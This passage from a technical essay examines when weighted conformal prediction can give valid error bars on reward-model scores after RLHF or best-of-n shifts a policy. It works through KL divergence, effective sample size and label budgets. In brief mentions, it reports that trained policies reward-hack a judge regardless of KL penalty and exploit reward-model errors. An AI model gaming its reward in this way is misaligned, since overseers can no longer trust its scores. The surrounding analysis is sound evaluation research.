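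The premise fails if the system that generated the calibration responses cut off unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, a common setting, keeps only the most likely tokens that together have, for example, 90% of the probability. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this setting to generate responses during training. If a developer collected calibration responses the same way, tokens outside the reference policy's top 90% could not appear, but the optimized policy may favor some of them. Sampling the calibration responses from the full distribution avoids the problem. The deployed policy can still use nucleus sampling, as long as the ratio uses that policy's truncated probabilities.

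Even with full sampling, a response with a tiny probability is unlikely to appear in the calibration set. *Rebellious Student* (2026) examined positions where training had substantially changed the next-token distribution and measured how likely the new top token had been before. One training method promoted tokens with a probability below 0.001 more than ten times as often as the other methods tested. If a response depends on two such tokens, the reference policy would generate it less than once in a million attempts. A calibration set of a few thousand labels would almost certainly contain no example.

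### Premise 3: knowing the ratio

When the shift comes from a change of policy, the developer can compute the ratio by summing the log probabilities of a response's tokens under each model and exponentiating the difference. Conformal Policy Control relies on this. Prinster and colleagues point out that a developer knows how each candidate policy would distribute its actions, even without knowing how the world will respond to a new action.

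In practice the probabilities are slightly uncertain. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) explains that generation and training software give different token probabilities even with identical model weights. Converting a response to text and back can also change its tokens. A log-probability error of 0.001 nats per token, always in the same direction, changes the ratio of a 500-token response by a factor of about 1.65.

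Such errors may still do little harm. Pournaderi proves that an error in the weights affects coverage only to the extent that it is related to the nonconformity score, and finds that the loss of coverage can be a tenth of what the total variation distance suggests. If the numerical errors are unrelated to where the reward model is wrong, the developer can probably ignore them.

A developer who uses the model through a commercial interface may not see response probabilities. They can still estimate the ratio for best-of-n, because it depends only on how scores rank. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from extra samples alone.

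New prompts are harder to handle because the full ratio is the policy's ratio times the prompt's ratio, and the developer has to estimate the prompt's ratio from text. Pournaderi notes that no procedure using only the calibration data and the estimated weights can determine whether those weights describe the real new distribution.

### Premise 4: how much information the weights leave

Reweighting becomes less effective as the policy moves further from the reference policy. Suppose training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, and the reference policy's reward scores for each prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The result below is a calculation from these assumptions, not a published measurement.

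1. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Let t = s/β, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which a response's score exceeds the average for its prompt. The ratio is then w = exp(tz − t²/2), which averages 1 under the reference policy.
2. Under the optimized policy, z is still normal with standard deviation 1, but its mean is t. The KL divergence is the average of log w under this policy, t² − t²/2 = t²/2.
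3. Under the reference policy, the average of w² is exp(2t² − t²) = exp(t²), which equals exp(2·KL).
4. The effective share of labels is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight, or **exp(−2·KL)**.

| KL (nats) | Average gain in score (standard deviations) | Labels worth one unweighted label | Minimum for any score distribution | Labels for a finite 90% interval on a typical response |
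|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 24 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 55 | 7.4 | 67 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 403 | 20 | 181 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 22,000 | 148 | 1,340 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 485 million | 22,000 | 198,000 |

The fourth column doesn't depend on scores being normally distributed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the average squared weight is at least exp(KL) and can exceed it by any amount. At 5 nats, each effective label therefore requires at least 148 actual labels, whatever the distribution of scores.

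Even more labels are needed when the KL divergence varies between prompts. If it is 1 nat on half of the prompts and 3 nats on the other half, the average is 2 nats, but one effective label takes 205 actual labels, compared with 55 if the divergence were 2 nats on every prompt.

Best-of-n needs far fewer labels. At n = 16 the divergence is 1.84 nats, for which the normal formula gives 39 labels per effective label, but the real figure is about 8 because no weight can exceed 16. The figure still rises with n, to about 128 at n = 256.

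The strongest reply to this calculation is in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), which proves that reweighting needs roughly exp(KL) samples for an accurate estimate. At 5 nats, that is 148 samples instead of 22,000. The average squared weight is so large mainly because extremely rare responses have enormous weights, and a sample of realistic size usually contains none of them.

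Both figures matter for conformal intervals. A 90% interval is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least nine times the new response's weight. The median weight under the optimized policy is exp(KL), so a typical response needs about 9·exp(KL) labels, as in the last column. It usually needs more, since a small sample tends to miss the largest weights. Responses with weights above the median also need more. With 1,000 labels whose weights add up to 1,000, the interval covers the whole rating scale for 9% of new responses at a KL of 2 nats and for 54% at 5 nats.

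The threshold is also imprecise at these values, because the exact theorem, as *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates it, contains a term for how widely the log ratio varies. With normal scores and a KL divergence of 5 nats, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.2 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 24 in either direction.

Real ratios can be worse than a normal distribution predicts. Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses sampled with out-of-date weights and tracked the effective sample size of the ratios. It fell below half the actual sample size at step 11, three steps earlier than a normal distribution predicted. Reweighting also began to fail at step 11.

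### KL values in current training runs

Published KL values vary widely, partly because some are for a whole response and others for a single token. The KL controller's target was 3.0 nats in the medical-explanation study and is 6.0 in an example configuration for Llama 3.1 8B in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If these targets apply to whole responses, it takes about 400 labels to get one effective label at 3.0 nats and about 163,000 at 6.0.

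Reinforcement learning also tends to produce a larger KL divergence than best-of-n. Lambert puts the difference at about a factor of ten in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Ten times the divergence of best-of-16 is about 18 nats, at which even the minimum number of labels required is above 60 million.

In *Closing the Loop* (2026), KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084 nats during a successful run on grade-school mathematics. If 0.084 is the total for a whole response, the labels would keep 85% of their value, but if it is an average per token, it would add up to about 17 nats over 200 tokens. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports per-token values for models fine-tuned again after RLHF. Most stayed within 0.3 nats per token of their starting point, which could still add up to 60 nats over 200 tokens and require far more labels than any budget could cover.

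The ratio for a response is a product over all its tokens, so a few large changes can make it large even if training leaves most tokens alone. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found almost no change at more than 83% of token positions after one form of training with checkable rewards and no KL penalty, and at more than 98% after another. Two percent of a 500-token response is ten tokens, and if each adds half a nat to the log ratio, the total is 5 nats.

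A developer therefore has to measure KL for the policy in question, over whole responses. Figures from other models are a poor guide, since *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that the KL of a well-tuned run depends on model size. The KL in the training log can also be the wrong measure. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) study "reference resets", which replace the reference policy during training. After a reset, the logged KL no longer measures the distance from the policy whose responses people rated. They also note that recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, which leaves nothing in the objective to limit KL.

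A stronger penalty would preserve more of the labels' value but reduce the gain in reward, and it wouldn't necessarily make the policy better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against a judge without a penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. All of the policies showed similar reward hacking according to a stronger judge.

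*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that a KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy within the range of its data, and proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, χ². Because χ² is the average squared likelihood ratio minus 1, limiting it also limits how much weighting reduces the effective number of labels. If χ² is at most 9, the effective sample size is at least a tenth of the actual number of labels.

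Some training methods shrink the ratios by replacing the product of a response's token ratios with their geometric mean, as *VESPO* (2026) describes. This keeps updates stable, but the geometric mean is not the likelihood ratio, so the coverage proof doesn't apply to it.

### The same quantity in a bound on reward error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, reach the average squared ratio from another direction. They ask how far a policy's average reward score can be from its average true reward, when the reward model was trained on responses from earlier policies. Their *coverage coefficient* is

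C = √(1 + χ²),

where χ² compares the new distribution of prompts and responses with the one used to train the reward model. C² is therefore the number of labels worth one unweighted label, if the calibration set comes from that training distribution. The bound is

|average reward error under the new policy| ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the training distribution).

The average error under the new policy equals the average, under the old distribution, of the ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root-mean-square ratio, C, times the root-mean-square error.

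With normal scores and no change in prompts, C is exp(KL). Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.05. The bound is then 0.37 at a KL divergence of 2 nats. It reaches 1 at 3 nats and is uninformative at larger divergences.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a policy coefficient, with the policy coefficient taken at the worst prompt. In the earlier example, where legal questions rise from 10% to 50% of prompts, the squared prompt coefficient is 2.8. For a policy at 2 nats, this shift raises the number of labels needed for each effective label from 55 to about 150, even if the developer knows both ratios exactly.

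This bound can't replace an interval because it limits an average and gives no range for any single response. The developer also generally can't observe the reward model's error against the true reward from pairwise comparisons.

### Premise 5: keeping the labels out of the choice

The last premise holds if the developer sets the calibration labels aside before training and uses them only to compute the final intervals. Few projects do this, because developers also need data to compare checkpoints, tune the penalty and rerun training, and they are tempted to reuse the calibration labels when human labels are expensive.

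The developer can still choose from a limited list of M candidate policies, provided the list is fixed without looking at the labels. In Pournaderi's bound, the probability that one policy's coverage falls short by more than a given margin shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. The probability that this happens for at least one of the M candidates is at most M times as large. To keep that probability at 10% with the same margin, the developer needs twice as many labels for ten candidates as for one, and three times as many for 100. Tang and colleagues find a similar logarithmic penalty for selecting a checkpoint with the same prompts and responses used to evaluate it.

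This argument requires a list that doesn't depend on the labels. If the developer trains the next reward model on the labels or uses each result to design the next run, they need new labels or a method built for feedback, such as Conformal Policy Control.

### Labeling the final policy's responses

The simplest repair doesn't use weights at all:

1. Finish training, then freeze the policy, the reward model and the sampling settings.
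2. Draw random prompts from those that users send, and sample one response to each.
3. Have people rate these responses.
4. Run ordinary split conformal prediction on the ratings.

New responses now come from the same distribution as the calibration responses, so the data are exchangeable again. The likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere, which satisfies premises 2 to 4. Premise 5 holds because the developer chose the policy before the labels existed. The only remaining assumption is a weaker form of premise 1, that raters do not change after calibration.

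The guarantee is still marginal, and it doesn't improve the reward model. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's errors, those errors appear as often in the calibration set as they do in use, so the intervals widen. They may be too wide to be useful.

As with any calibration set, a 90% interval requires at least nine fresh ratings, and more are needed for coverage to vary less between calibration sets. With 1,000 ratings, using the 917th smallest error instead of the 901st ensures at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. To match 99 fresh ratings by reweighting, a developer would need about 5,400 old ones if the policy has moved 2 nats, and 2.2 million if it has moved 5. Reweighting mainly makes sense when the old ratings already exist and the policy has barely moved. At 1 nat, for instance, 1,000 old ratings are equivalent to about 135 new ones.

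The coverage guarantee weakens when the policy changes. Coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new policies, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. An update of 0.02 nats per response can therefore reduce the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 80%, and an update of 1.6 nats can reduce it to almost zero. Adding best-of-n sampling to a frozen policy also changes the distribution of responses. The developer can reuse the old labels by reweighting them, which loses little information when the update is small. At 0.02 nats, the effective sample size is still 96% of the original. Labeling new responses from the current policy in effect resets the KL divergence to zero.

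When RLHF is repeated in rounds, a developer could hold out some of each round's preference labels for calibration and reweight them only for the change in policy made in that round. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, each of four rounds collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, using responses from the latest policy. Two findings complicate this plan. Restarting each round from the original model was a robust choice, but it could make successive policies very different. Training the reward model on all preferences collected so far also worked much better than the alternatives, so holding out labels for calibration takes useful data away from training. (The developer can add those labels to the training data after they stop using the intervals based on them.) Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design, so error bars were still needed even with new labels.

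Even a frozen policy's answers come from a new distribution when the prompts change. If users start asking legal questions, for example, the developer needs ratings of the policy's answers to them.

The table compares four settings in which the developer reuses labels collected before the latest change.

| Setting | 1. Stable raters | 2. Responses possible before | 3. Known ratio | 4. Enough information | 5. Labels kept out of the choice |
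|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Plausible with the same raters and instructions | Yes | Yes, from score ranks | Yes for small n; about n/2 labels per effective label | Yes, if the developer fixes n in advance |
| One training run | Plausible with the same raters and instructions | Formally, with full sampling | Yes, with both models' token probabilities | Feasible up to about 2 nats, rarely at 5 | Yes, with a calibration set used for nothing else |
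| Repeated rounds with new labels | Doubtful if guidelines or raters change between rounds | Formally, with full sampling | Yes, if the developer keeps the policy that wrote the labeled responses | Depends on the KL since the latest labels | Only if each round holds out its own labels |
| New domain | Doubtful if the domain needs new raters or instructions | No, if the domain brings new kinds of prompts | No, the developer must estimate it | Depends on the overlap; none without it | Yes, if the policy was fixed beforehand |
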